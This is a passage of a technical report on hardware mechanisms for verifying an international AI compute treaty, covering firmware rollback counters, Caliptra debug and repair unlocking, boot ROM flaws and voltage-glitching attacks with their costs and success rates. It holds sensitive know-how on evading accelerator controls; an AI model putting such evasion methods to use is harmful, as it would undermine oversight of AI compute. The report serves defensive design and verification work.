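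A separate security chip can protect its counter from outside changes, but the owner can replace the chip with one that has a lower count. Arm therefore requires such a chip to be cryptographically paired with the processor. The H100 relies on a separate chip, the CEC, for at least part of its rollback protection. Unless the GPU is paired with its CEC, only a counter in the GPU itself can stop an owner who replaces the CEC from loading older firmware. NVIDIA's Ampere cards without a CEC still had rollback protection, so that generation presumably stored the minimum allowed firmware version on the GPU die.

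Arm also describes a safer way to store minimum firmware versions in flash memory. The processor keeps the versions in a table in flash and a single counter on the die. It authenticates the table with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the counter's current value. Every change to the table raises the counter, so a saved copy of an earlier table fails authentication. An accelerator under a treaty would have to stay off if the table were missing, because otherwise the owner could erase the table to reset the minimum versions to zero.

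| Location of the counter | Can the owner restore a lower value? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the accelerator's die | No | Each increase uses up a fuse |
| Separate chip, not paired | Yes, by replacing the chip | The accelerator cannot recognize a substitute |
| Separate chip, paired with the accelerator | Not by replacing the chip | The accelerator must support the pairing |
| Ordinary flash memory | Yes, from a saved copy | Almost no protection against the owner |
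| Table in flash, tied to a counter on the die | No | Losing the table can disable the accelerator |

### The supply of fuses

Fuses cannot hold an ordinary binary counter because a burned fuse cannot be restored. Going from 3 to 4 in binary, for example, changes 011 to 100, which would require restoring two burned fuses. A counter that rises after the chip is sold therefore usually needs one fuse for each step. DRIVE computers use both a binary number and single-step fuses in the counter for their first piece of replaceable firmware. NVIDIA burns a seven-bit binary number, from 0 to 127, at the factory. Another 32 fuses allow up to 32 increases in the field, and the computer adds the number of increases to the factory number.

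Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in its fuse memory. That estimate was for recording used licenses, but an additional rollback counter would need some of the same bits. Arm requires at least 64 values for each counter that protects trusted firmware, while Jetson and Caliptra both have 128 bits. If the counter increased once every three months, 20 spare fuses would last five years and 128 would last 32.

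Vendors can make the fuses last longer by raising the minimum version only when they need to retire an older release. They can also protect several pieces of firmware with one counter. Jetson computers don't have enough fuses for every piece, so a configuration file lists the minimum version of each one, and the fuses protect only the version of that file. In NVIDIA's example, an engineer installs version 3 of a program that runs later in the boot process, then tries to return to version 1. The computer sees that the configuration file requires at least version 3 and stops booting. A Hopper GPU might need a similar arrangement, because the FSP's firmware, the FMC and GSP-RM could each have an older version that ignores the module.

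If the fuses run out, Arm requires the counter to stay at its maximum. The accelerator can still run new firmware, but if a release turns out to have a flaw, the vendor can no longer use the counter to block it.

### Recovering from a faulty update

Data-center operators sometimes have good reasons to go back to older firmware. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* treats downgrading as an ordinary task for administrators of the DGX H100, the company's eight-GPU server, and a 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still lists it. If every accelerator raised its counter as soon as it received version 5, and version 5 then crashed under heavy load, a whole data center might be out of action until the vendor released version 6.

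Arm therefore allows the processor to test new firmware before raising the counter, as long as the counter rises eventually. That is too loose for a treaty, because the owner could delay the increase and still load older firmware. A better solution is to separate the security version from the release number, as Caliptra does. The vendor could then publish releases 5.0 and 5.1, which both require the module and have security version 5. An owner could switch between them freely but could not return to security version 4. Only the move from 4 to 5 would be irreversible, and the parties could try it on a few hundred accelerators before requiring it everywhere.

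Recovery features can also undo the protection. Arm permits makers to reset the counter, for example during a factory reset, if the reset is at least as secure as firmware signing. Under that rule, the vendor alone could authorize a return to version 4, so a treaty would have to forbid resets or require the module's approval. Caliptra has a fuse that turns off the version check. Unlike burning a fuse in the counter, burning this one weakens the chip, so someone would have to lock it before the accelerator reached its owner.

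### Revoking the key that signed the old firmware

Vendors can also block old firmware by retiring the key that signed it. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra accepts up to four conventional vendor keys, each with a fuse that revokes it. The post-quantum keys have similar fuses. If the vendor signed every release through version 4 with the first conventional key, and version 5 with the second, burning the first key's fuse would block all the earlier releases.

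Revoking a signing key can block firmware that a version counter would allow, such as a test release that the vendor's engineers signed with a high version number, or a file that someone signed with a stolen key and numbered as they liked. But with four keys, only three can be revoked if one is to remain for signing new releases, and revoking a key also blocks any good releases signed with it. Someone still has to burn the fuse to revoke a key, so an owner who wants to keep the old firmware can again do nothing.

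In the scheme Arm describes, the vendor keeps a root key offline and uses it to sign a list of the current signing keys. To revoke a key, the vendor issues a new list that omits it and has a higher version number. This avoids a fixed limit of four keys. But revocation then also depends on a rollback counter, because the owner could bring back the old list unless the chip compares the list's version number with a counter on the die.

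Whether the owner can load older firmware may also depend on the CEC. NVIDIA's Ampere cards without that chip lacked key revocation. If the CEC alone stores the revocations, an owner who replaced it could use the revoked keys again.

### NVIDIA's rule for Hopper firmware

NVIDIA already restricts some firmware downgrades on Hopper systems that use Secure AI, its name for confidential computing on its GPUs. In the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA lists rolling back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" for Secure AI customers with an HGX Hopper board, which carries several GPUs. NVIDIA does not explain what enforces this rule.

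The CEC may store a minimum version, or the GPU may store one in its fuses. The rule could also only limit which combinations NVIDIA tests and supports. Release notes for the DGX H100 don't show which explanation is correct. NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* and *Version 25.12.2* both list GPU firmware package 1.8.1, but neither mentions a counter or a ban on downgrades.

NVIDIA uses similar wording for other parts. Its *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out a return to versions before 40.45.1020. Once a DGX H100 server has bundle 26.07.2, its retimers, which clean up signals on the links between components, also reject firmware from older bundles. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* attributes this to a "design limitation", and it happens even though the retimer firmware has the same version number in both bundles. A failed downgrade is therefore weak evidence for a rollback counter.

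For a treaty, it matters what enforces the rule against older firmware. If only the update software enforces it, an owner can presumably bypass it by writing directly to the flash memory. If the CEC enforces it, the owner may have to replace a chip on every board. A counter in the GPU would stop both methods. NVIDIA would have to disclose which of these applies, and inspectors could confirm this on sample boards.

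### When a new release removes the restriction

In 2021, NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards so that more of them would go to gamers. It then accidentally released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it. Petrie expects a licensing check to be simpler to build than the mining limit, which had to distinguish mining from other work. A simpler check would still be vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

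A rollback counter doesn't help when the faulty release is the newest one. Suppose the counter is at 5 and the vendor accidentally publishes a version 6 that doesn't check for the module. Every accelerator whose boot ROM checks only the vendor's signature and the counter will accept it. The vendor can release version 7 and ask owners to raise the counter to 7, but an owner who wants to avoid the module will keep version 6 and can use that one download to free the whole fleet. Petrie likewise notes that an owner who has not updated past a release with a security flaw can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

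Testing each release more carefully would make such mistakes rarer. A stronger remedy is for the boot ROM to require the module's approval for each file. It would then refuse version 6, which would not be on the module's list. This would also protect against a vendor that deliberately signed firmware that ignores the module.

### What an inspector can learn from the counter

An accelerator can report its counter's value through attestation. If accelerator 1047 reports a value of 5, and its boot ROM enforces the counter, the inspector knows that the accelerator will not load firmware version 4. This evidence stays valid longer than a report of which firmware is running, because the owner could change the firmware an hour after the inspection but could not lower the counter. One report from each accelerator would be enough until the parties wanted a higher minimum version.

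The signed report has to include the counter, though, and Petrie notes that makers may need to add it. NVIDIA's manual for the management controller on its switch trays lists a command that shows the firmware's minimum security version. But the owner runs the management controller and could alter the command's output if it isn't signed.

Caliptra's boot ROM computes a hash from the counter, the firmware's security version, the fuse that turns off the version check, whether debugging is enabled, and several other settings. It uses this hash to derive the key that identifies the running firmware. An inspector who knows what the settings should be can compute the expected hash and compare it. Old firmware cannot be mistaken for version 5, because the boot ROM derives a different key for it. The counter covers only Caliptra's own firmware, so the report would also need the minimum versions for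 the rest of the accelerator's firmware.

Inspectors who find a counter at 5 learn nothing about accelerators that the owner has hidden. They also can't conclude that every release from version 5 onward requires the module. To check that, they would have to examine the releases themselves, including any that the vendor had published by mistake and withdrawn.

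## Can debug and repair access get around the module?

A rollback counter keeps old firmware off an accelerator, but someone with access to the chip's debug port may be able to bypass the boot check. An engineer can use such a port to halt a processor, change its memory and resume execution, so the new code runs without being checked.

### Why chips have test and debug ports

A large accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and some chips leave the factory with defects. To find the defects, designers link the chip's storage elements into long scan chains. A tester shifts a known pattern of bits into the chains, runs the chip briefly, shifts the result out and compares it with the expected one. Anyone with scan access can therefore read or change almost any bit in the chip, including the one that records whether the module's signature passed the check.

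Engineers debug a chip's processors through a standard port called JTAG. Silicon Labs, which makes chips for connected devices, warns that an attacker could use an open debug port to reprogram a device, query it or interfere with its operation. Caliptra deliberately supports reprogramming. CHIPS Alliance requires that engineers be able to load the control unit's memory through JTAG at power-on, in a secured debug mode in which the unit can run code that has not passed the usual signature check.

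Makers need these ports to test new chips and diagnose failed ones, so they close the ports in stages as the chip moves from the factory to the customer.

### Caliptra's lifecycle states

Caliptra's subsystem records each chip's lifecycle state in fuses, and a hardware block called the lifecycle controller opens or closes the ports to match. A chip can only move forward through the states. Most moves require a token, which works like a password. The table combines the hardware specification with CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

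| State | What is open | How a chip enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing | Every blank chip starts here |
| Test, unlocked | Scan chains and JTAG access to the processors | From raw, with a token that all chips of the design share; from a locked test state, with a token stored in the chip |
| Test, locked | Nothing | The tester closes the chip after testing or before transport |
| Manufacturing | A chip-wide debug port, if the maker includes one; the processors only after a further debug token | With the manufacturing token |
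| Production | Nothing, unless someone signs a debug unlock | With the production token |
| Final production | Same as production, but the chip can never enter repair | With the final-production token |
| Repair (RMA, for return merchandise authorization) | Scan chains and JTAG access to the processors | With a signal on a pin and, from manufacturing or production, the repair token |
| Scrap | Nothing, and the processors cannot run | From any state, with a signal on a pin but no token |

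The lifecycle controller has its own small port that works in every state. The port accepts tokens and shows which state the chip is in, so an inspector could use it to check individual accelerators.

In the manufacturing state, the debug token is a fixed 256-bit number. The boot ROM hashes it and compares the result with the value stored in the fuses. Anyone who learns the token can reuse it on every chip that shares it. CHIPS Alliance accepts this simpler method because chips in the manufacturing state should still be in an authorized facility. Production chips require signatures instead because they are in the owner's hands.

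### Unlocking a production chip

CHIPS Alliance specifies the unlocking of a production chip as follows:

1. A technician sets a debug pin before the chip leaves reset and requests a production unlock.
2. Before any debug port opens, the hardware clears the device's secrets from its working registers, including the factory secret that gives the chip its permanent identity.
3. The technician asks for one of up to eight debug levels.
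4. The boot ROM replies with the chip's 32-byte identity and a 48-byte nonce.
5. Whoever holds the unlock keys for that level signs the identity, the nonce and the level with both a conventional key and a post-quantum key. The technician sends the chip both signatures and both public keys, in a message of 7,500 bytes.
6. The boot ROM hashes the two public keys together and compares the result with the hash in the fuses for that level. It then checks both signatures. If everything matches, it grants the level.

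One level opens JTAG access to the core and the control unit. The chip's maker decides what the other levels open, and can use a set of override registers to add scan access to the rest of the chip. Inspectors would need the maker's full list of levels because the standard design shows only part of it.

The unlock lasts until the next cold boot, when the chip starts again from power-off. The technician then needs new signatures because the nonce has changed. Each approval therefore unlocks one accelerator for one session, though a session could last for months if the power stays on.

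### What erasing the secrets does not protect

Caliptra clears the secrets so that nobody can read them through the debug port. A treaty is meant to control computation, though, and an accelerator that has lost its secrets may still be able to compute. In the signing design, the accelerator uses only public keys to check the module's approval, so clearing its secrets doesn't stop someone who controls the processor from skipping the check.

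The decryption design resists debug and repair access better. Without its own secret, the accelerator cannot unwrap the firmware key or prove its identity to the module. But an owner who already has an unencrypted copy of the firmware could load it through the debug port.

In either design, the maker could hold the arithmetic units in reset whenever a debug port is open. Repair engineers could not then test the largest part of the chip, so the maker might reserve one debug level for those units and guard its keys more closely than the keys for other levels.

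Attestation shows whether a chip is unlocked for debugging. According to CHIPS Alliance, the certificate for the first replaceable firmware carries a debug flag if the chip is unlocked, and other flags if it is still unprovisioned or in manufacturing. An unlocked chip cannot attest as a locked one, because the hardware replaces its factory secret with a publicly known debug value, and any identity key derived from that value will not match the chip's real one.

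After a cold boot, however, the real secret and the normal certificate return, and the certificate doesn't show that a debug session took place. An owner could unlock debug access on an accelerator between inspections and cold-boot it before the next one. Designers could prevent this by having the boot ROM burn a fuse before each unlock and include the number of burned fuses in attestation.

### Who would hold the unlock keys?

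The factory burns the hashes of the unlock keys into the fuses during the manufacturing state, so the chip's maker, or someone it chooses, would normally hold the private keys. If that remained true under a treaty, the maker could bypass the module on any accelerator, and so could a government able to compel the maker.

Makers may also pass on the power to unlock debug access. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes a scheme in which a company that receives an access certificate can produce unlimited unlock tokens without going back to the issuer, and can authorize third parties to debug the device. This is convenient for a repair business, but a treaty body would lose track of who could unlock the accelerators.

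Caliptra's boot ROM could support a two-party rule without any change, because it requires two signatures but does not require one party to hold both private keys. The vendor could keep the conventional key and the treaty body the post-quantum one, so that neither could unlock a chip alone. The drawback is that the two signatures would no longer serve as backups for each other. If a quantum computer could forge the vendor's signature, only the treaty body's would still protect the chip, which is a reason to give the treaty body the post-quantum key.

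The treaty body's debug key would be safer offline at the treaty body than in the module, even if each repair then took a few days longer to approve. The module could hold the key, since it already signs messages that contain a nonce and a device identity. But accelerators need debugging far less often than they restart, so there is little reason to keep a debug key in the owner's building.

The rule has to cover all eight levels. The factory could leave unneeded levels blank, since nobody can find a pair of keys whose hash is all zeros, and then lock that group of fuses. In Caliptra's standard layout, that group also includes the fuse that turns off the firmware version check, so one lock protects both.

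### Repair or permanent closure

A chip in the final production state cannot enter the repair state, but it still accepts a signed debug unlock. To close the chip completely, the factory would also have to leave every debug level blank.

Nobody could then use the ports to find out why an accelerator had failed. If hundreds of accelerators in a data center developed the same fault, the maker would have to work from outside measurements or cut the chips open. Inspectors who suspected tampering would have the same difficulty.

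The repair route stays open in ordinary production and is less well protected than the signed unlock. It requires a fixed 16-byte token, with no nonce, and a signal on a pin, which an owner who controls the board can supply. As with the modules' secrets, each accelerator would need its own repair token. Otherwise, one token leaked from a repair center could give access to the whole fleet.

A chip in the repair state can never return to production. CHIPS Alliance regards it as no longer part of the active fleet, but its processors still work, so an owner who obtained the repair token could presumably keep using it. A treaty could allow repair tokens only at a supervised facility that scraps each chip after examining it. An inspector could confirm through the lifecycle port that the chip had been scrapped. The maker would also have to ensure that the arithmetic units cannot run once Caliptra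 no longer works.

The signed unlock is better for most repairs because it applies to only one chip, expires with the session and can have a narrow scope. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* recommends a similar method for failure analysis because it preserves memory contents, and notes that an authorization can be limited to a single debug port.

Some repairs don't need debug access. On certain Hopper GPUs, diagnostics run before a return can burn fuses to disable a faulty memory channel, and the GPU keeps working. NVIDIA introduced this to avoid unnecessary returns. However, the repair changes the hardware measurements in the GPU's attestation, which older drivers treated as a failure. Inspectors would need a record of such repairs to distinguish them from tampering.

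### Chips that leave before anyone locks them

Makers give early chips, called engineering samples, to their own developers and to partners who are preparing boards and software. Both groups need debug access, so a sample may stay in a test or manufacturing state for its whole life. It may also lack the module's key, because the factory burns the key hashes only in the manufacturing state.

Thieves or a complicit factory could also divert ordinary chips before the last step. The main protection on a blank Caliptra chip is the token that takes it out of the raw state. The token's hash is part of the circuit design, so it is the same on every chip. Anyone with the token could open a blank chip, choose the later tokens and burn in their own firmware keys. The chip would then accept firmware that neither the vendor nor the module had signed. If the token leaked, the maker could change it only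 in a new version of the silicon.

Locked test states protect chips on the way from one factory to another, but only if someone uses them. The other defense is accounting, in which inspectors would have to match the number of working chips from the wafers with the number the factory had locked or scrapped. Small losses could matter. If one chip in 500 went missing from a run of a million, the thief would have 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The thief would still need to package them, add memory and boards, and find firmware that worked.

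A treaty would have to count engineering samples as unrestricted accelerators. The maker could make only a few, record where each one goes, and scrap them once the product ships.

### NVIDIA's debug tokens

NVIDIA also uses signed debug tokens for its network cards and switches. In the process described in NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator*, one tool creates a token file, a dedicated server signs it, and a second tool, mlxconfig, applies the signed token to the device. The tools can process every suitable device on a host in one batch. Access to the signing server is therefore the main barrier, and an owner with that access could unlock a large fleet almost as easily as a single device.

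Some of these devices report the use of tokens. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists two bits for each of three kinds of token. One shows whether someone has applied the token since the last reset, and the other shows whether it is in use. A verifier should expect all six bits to be clear. A restart erases this record, as it does Caliptra's debug flag. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field that shows whether debug facilities are enabled on a GPU, but it is not yet established which key can enable them.

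The effects of a debug token can also outlast it. NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* instructs operators to remove the token after use and then erase the storage of the management controllers and the main processor. An owner who wanted to keep changes made during the debug session would skip the erasure, so a treaty could not rely on it.

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a misconfiguration in its Hopper and Blackwell systems that could let an attacker set debug access to an unsafe level. The GPU's firmware was supposed to keep that access at a safe level. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 4.2 out of 10 and lists denial of service as a possible result. The flaw affected Hopper firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0. GCVE (2025) describes the same kind of flaw in the LS10, a switch chip in these systems, and records no known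 exploitation.

Neither record shows that anyone used the flaw to run unsigned firmware. But the flaw suggests that a signed unlock procedure is not enough if replaceable firmware can also set the debug level. The fix is newer firmware, which an owner seeking debug access would not install. NVIDIA prohibits downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This cutoff matches the affected versions, so the flaw may be one reason for the rule. For a boot lock, the debug level should depend only on fuses and the boot ROM.

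### Settings that change without new firmware

An owner may be able to change what approved firmware does without opening a debug port. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the FSP has a system called Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC), whose settings, called knobs, include memory error correction, confidential computing, sharing one GPU among virtual machines, and the NVLink connections between GPUs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for later boots.

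Suppose a treaty allowed accelerators to run only with NVLink disabled, to make large training runs harder. If a setting controlled NVLink, the owner could get the module's approval for the permitted firmware and then turn NVLink back on. The firmware's hash would not change, so the module would approve the next boot as well.

The module's approval therefore has to cover the settings too. At boot, the accelerator could add a hash of every restricted setting to the message it sends, alongside the firmware's hash and the nonce, and the module would sign only if the settings were on its list. The accelerator would have to block any change to those settings until the next boot. Alternatively, the approved firmware could ignore the adjustable settings and use fixed values, leaving inspectors fewer settings to check.

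## Can the boot check itself fail?

The rules for firmware, debug access and settings all depend on the boot ROM enforcing them correctly. It may fail if its code contains a mistake or if someone disturbs the chip during a check. A mistake affects every accelerator with the same boot ROM, while a disturbance affects one at a time, usually only until the next restart.

### Mistakes in the boot ROM

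Makers can repair most firmware with an update, but boot ROM code is part of the silicon, though some chips allow small corrections to it. NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and robots, can apply boot ROM patches stored in its fuses (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*). Such patches would help a treaty only with new chips, because an owner who benefits from a flaw won't burn in the patch. The maker would also have to lock the patch fuses, because a patch could also remove a check.

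In 2018, researchers disclosed the best-known example in an NVIDIA chip, a boot ROM flaw in the older Tegra X1, which Nintendo used in its Switch console. The flaw let people run unsigned code, and neither company could repair the ROM in consoles already sold. The chip normally hides its boot ROM before it starts any other code, so researchers first had to disturb the power supply on a few consoles to read the ROM and find the flaw, which was present in all the consoles already sold.

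Caliptra's developers caught a similarly serious mistake while still working on the code. In August and September 2023, two consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 30 person-days reviewing it for Microsoft. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the boot ROM could verify one firmware image and then run another.

The cause was a hashing circuit that the boot ROM shared with other parts of the chip. A lock was supposed to let only one of them use the circuit at a time. The ROM read the lock's state and its holder in two separate steps, so if another processor on the chip changed the lock at the right moment between them, the ROM would proceed as if it had the circuit to itself. It could then receive the hash of a clean image while loading a malicious one.

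To exploit the flaw, an owner would have needed control of that other processor, but no laboratory equipment. The developers fixed it by moving firmware checks to a hashing circuit that only Caliptra's core can use, and NCC Group confirmed the fix in October. Any chip made with the old code would have kept the flaw permanently.

Formal verification can rule out some mistakes of this kind before manufacture. Engineers specify mathematically what the code must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. For a boot lock, they might prove that no firmware runs unless its hash matches the one the vendor and the module signed. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A proof based on the assumption that Caliptra's hashing circuit was private would not have revealed the flaw.

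Independent reviewers can question such assumptions, though they rarely have time to check everything. The NCC Group team reported 26 issues, including two high-risk and 13 informational ones. The code also contained hundreds of passages that bypassed the programming language's memory-safety checks, too many for the team to examine in full. When the reviewers later tested the fixes, they found another issue.

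Rival states would therefore want several reviews, each by people they trust, and a proprietary boot ROM makes this harder. Keeping the code secret does little for the maker, because a skilled owner can often read it from the chip, as Bittner and colleagues did with the Tegra X2.

### Disturbing the chip during a check

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and temperature. A voltage drop lasting a few millionths of a second can make it skip an instruction or misread a value. Causing such errors deliberately is called fault injection. During secure boot, a well-timed error can make the chip accept firmware with a bad signature. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot, and note that it can work on devices without protection against voltage changes.

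In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) tested one AMD EPYC server processor from each of three generations. The boot ROM in AMD's security processor compares a public key with a stored hash, and its designers assumed that the comparison would always give the right answer. The researchers disturbed the supply voltage, which made the ROM accept their own key and run firmware they had signed.

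The equipment cost about $42. Even after tuning, only 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded, but the equipment restarted the processor automatically and tried again about every three seconds. On average, it took 13.5 minutes to succeed on the oldest processor and 46.5 minutes on the newest. A 46-minute delay would hardly matter for an accelerator that then runs for weeks.

A disturbance can also have lasting effects if it exposes a secret. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the same weakness to extract an AMD processor's unique secret, which let them recover protected disk keys. They estimate that an attacker needs two to three hours with the computer.

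This weakens the argument that encryption would still protect an accelerator whose signature check had failed. An owner who extracted the accelerator's secret could pose as that accelerator and obtain the firmware key from the module. If the owner did this before leaving the treaty, withholding the key afterwards would not keep that firmware secret.

The boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X2 contains a test program that loads unsigned code. NVIDIA relied on fuses to disable the program in finished products, but Bittner and colleagues started it by disturbing the voltage while the chip was checking those fuses. The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts, but later ones took less than ten seconds. They describe their equipment as cheap and readily available but don't give a price.

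NVIDIA confirmed the result and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing X2 products, it suggested covering the sensitive wiring with resin and metal shielding, but an owner could move the chip to a different board. A better remedy for new chips is to leave such programs out of the ROM or make them require a signature too.

Microsoft's Xbox One is a closer parallel to a treaty accelerator, because its security had to hold against its owner. That security held for about 12 years. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that used two precisely timed voltage disturbances during one boot. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the attack lets unsigned code run at every level and that Microsoft cannot patch it.

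Hacking the Xbox One took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* adds that the attack is limited to the original console and impractical for widespread use.

A boot lock that lasted 12 years would outlive the accelerators it controlled. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that an accelerator lasts about three years, and points out that this limits the damage from an attack. But a government would have far more money and equipment than one console researcher. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they managed to obtain.

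None of these experiments tested an H100 or its successors, so they do not show that those chips have the same weaknesses. The H100 has a different security processor, and NVIDIA has known about the problem for years. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used electromagnetic pulses to cause memory errors in two newer NVIDIA robot computers, but did not target the boot process. But there is little reason to assume that the H100 would resist a determined owner. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the security features of such accelerators were designed for shared cloud computers and don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

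### Making a check harder to disturb

The simplest defense is to repeat the check. Suppose a disturbance defeats one check in 0.13% of attempts, as on the newest AMD processor, and an owner can make 1,100 attempts an hour. The owner would then need an average of about 42 minutes to defeat one check, about 22 days to defeat two independent checks in the same boot, and about 47 years to defeat three.

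These figures apply only if defeating one check doesn't make the next one easier to defeat. Caliptra's boot ROM already repeated some checks, but Kisliakov and colleagues found that some of the repeats ran a fixed number of clock cycles after the first check. An attacker who knew when to disturb the first check would also know when to disturb the second. The developers added another comparison and a delay of random length. They also protected the firmware version check, which they had overlooked.

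Random delays help because an attacker usually times the disturbance from something visible outside the chip, such as activity on the wires to the flash memory. Designers can also store "pass" and "fail" as long patterns that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. A counter can confirm that the processor has run every required step.

A longer wait before each check would slow attempts to defeat it. At one attempt a minute, defeating two independent checks would take more than a year on average. Data centers could probably tolerate an extra minute at startup, but the delay would only work if the owner could not shorten it by changing the clock.

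Software defenses like these reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but an owner can keep trying. Developers can also easily miss places that need them. Kisliakov and colleagues compare adding them throughout a large program to "playing whack-a-mole", and consider hardware defenses the most effective. Sensors on the chip can detect an abnormal voltage or a circuit that is responding too slowly, and stop the boot. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another.

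Bittner and colleagues think this approach is promising but warn that a sensor may miss some kinds of voltage change. Electromagnetic pulses can also cause errors without affecting the power supply. The strongest design would therefore combine sensors with repeated checks, and perhaps add a tamper-detecting enclosure to keep an attacker's equipment away from the chip.

### The cost of freeing a whole fleet

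Petrie defines the goal of an off-switch as preventing unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. By this standard, a boot ROM bug is usually worse than a weakness to physical disturbance, because the owner may be able to exploit the bug on all their chips with a single file, while a physical attack takes work on each chip.

But that work may not cost enough to stop a state. Buhren and Krachenfels took less than four hours to prepare an AMD processor for the disturbance, including the tuning. If unprotected accelerators were as easy to disturb, 20 technicians could prepare 10,000 of them in a year at four hours each, with about $420,000 worth of equipment. The equipment's main component is small enough to stay inside a server, where it could repeat the disturbance at every start without a technician.

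Two independent checks would delay each accelerator by an average of 22 days, but the owner could run the attempts on all of them at once. The defenses therefore have to make each boot take years, or make the preparation much harder.

Ansari's 2026 review of hardware mechanisms sorts adversaries by the attacks they could realistically carry out:

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the defense should achieve |
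|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding license costs or reporting rules | Modified firmware where secure boot is weak; flaws in the license check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups other than states | Voltage disturbances; recovering keys from power use or radio emissions, on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States with specialized chip laboratories | Editing circuits, probing opened chips, reverse engineering; compromising the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

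Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This argument is convincing for laboratory work on opened chips, but less so for voltage disturbances, which need little money and no specialized laboratory once someone has developed the method. A state could also use any attack in the first two rows, and it could automate the cheap ones across its own data centers.

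The parties could measure this risk before relying on the lock. Independent laboratories could try to disturb the boot check on sample accelerators and report how long preparation took, how many attempts succeeded and how many chips they ruined. Their results would replace the guess about the cost per chip with an estimate, although a state might have better methods than the laboratories.

When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat than tampering with individual chips. Someone at the designer, chip factory or packaging plant could insert a backdoor that bypasses the check in every chip from that production run. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to compare with it. Inspectors would need to include the boot ROM in that comparison, since changing a few bits there could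 disable the check.

If a way around the boot ROM became known after the accelerators were in use, the module could not regain control of the affected ones. It could withhold approval for any more firmware, but those accelerators could run firmware without its approval. The parties would have to remove or replace them, or rely on other controls until the accelerators became obsolete.

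## How long does the module's control last after boot?

A boot check controls only whether an accelerator starts, even if nobody can bypass it. Once the accelerator has checked the module's signature and erased the nonce, it does not need the module again until the next restart, and a server may run for months without restarting.

Suppose the owner expels the inspectors the day after the module approves the accelerators' firmware. The module stops signing when its authorization lapses, but accelerators that are already running don't need another signature. The owner would avoid restarting them, though some would still crash or lose power, so the number running would slowly fall. If 1% of the remaining accelerators needed a restart each day, half would still be running after 69 days, which could be long enough to finish a large training run.

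An owner may also be able to change firmware without restarting the server. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100's driver sends the main management firmware, GSP-RM, only after the security processor has started, so an administrator can presumably replace GSP-RM by reloading the driver. If the module approved firmware only at power-on, the owner could start with an approved GSP-RM and load a different one later. To prevent this, the security processor would have to request approval, with a new nonce, every time it started GSP-RM.

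### Flaws in approved firmware

If an approved file contains a flaw, the owner may be able to exploit it after the boot check to turn off a restriction. The file's hash stays the same, so the module would approve it again at the next boot.

Whether a flaw helps the owner depends on which layer it reaches. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers on NVIDIA's GPUs. Users' programs have the fewest privileges. The driver, which runs in the kernel of the host computer's operating system, allocates GPU memory and isolates programs from one another. The third layer is privileged hardware on the GPU, including the processor that runs GSP-RM. The owner already controls the first two layers through the host computer. A treaty's restrictions therefore belong in the third layer, and flaws there matter most.

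Many of the flaws published in 2026 are in the driver. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU software in May, the worst of them rated 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes a flaw in the driver's kernel layer that could give a user improper access to GPU resources.

On December 6, the South Korean company NHN Cloud announced that an intruder had exploited NVIDIA driver flaws to break into one of its regions and install malware. The intruder reached a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. NHN Cloud has not disclosed which flaws the intruder used, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The break-in was serious for NHN Cloud's customers, but a similar flaw would give a treaty-bound owner little, because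 the owner already controls the computer.

Lin and colleagues gained deeper access to the GPU without relying on a firmware bug. They used Rowhammer, a method in which a program reads rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighboring row. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change all the GPU's memory, and it went on to take full control of the host computer.

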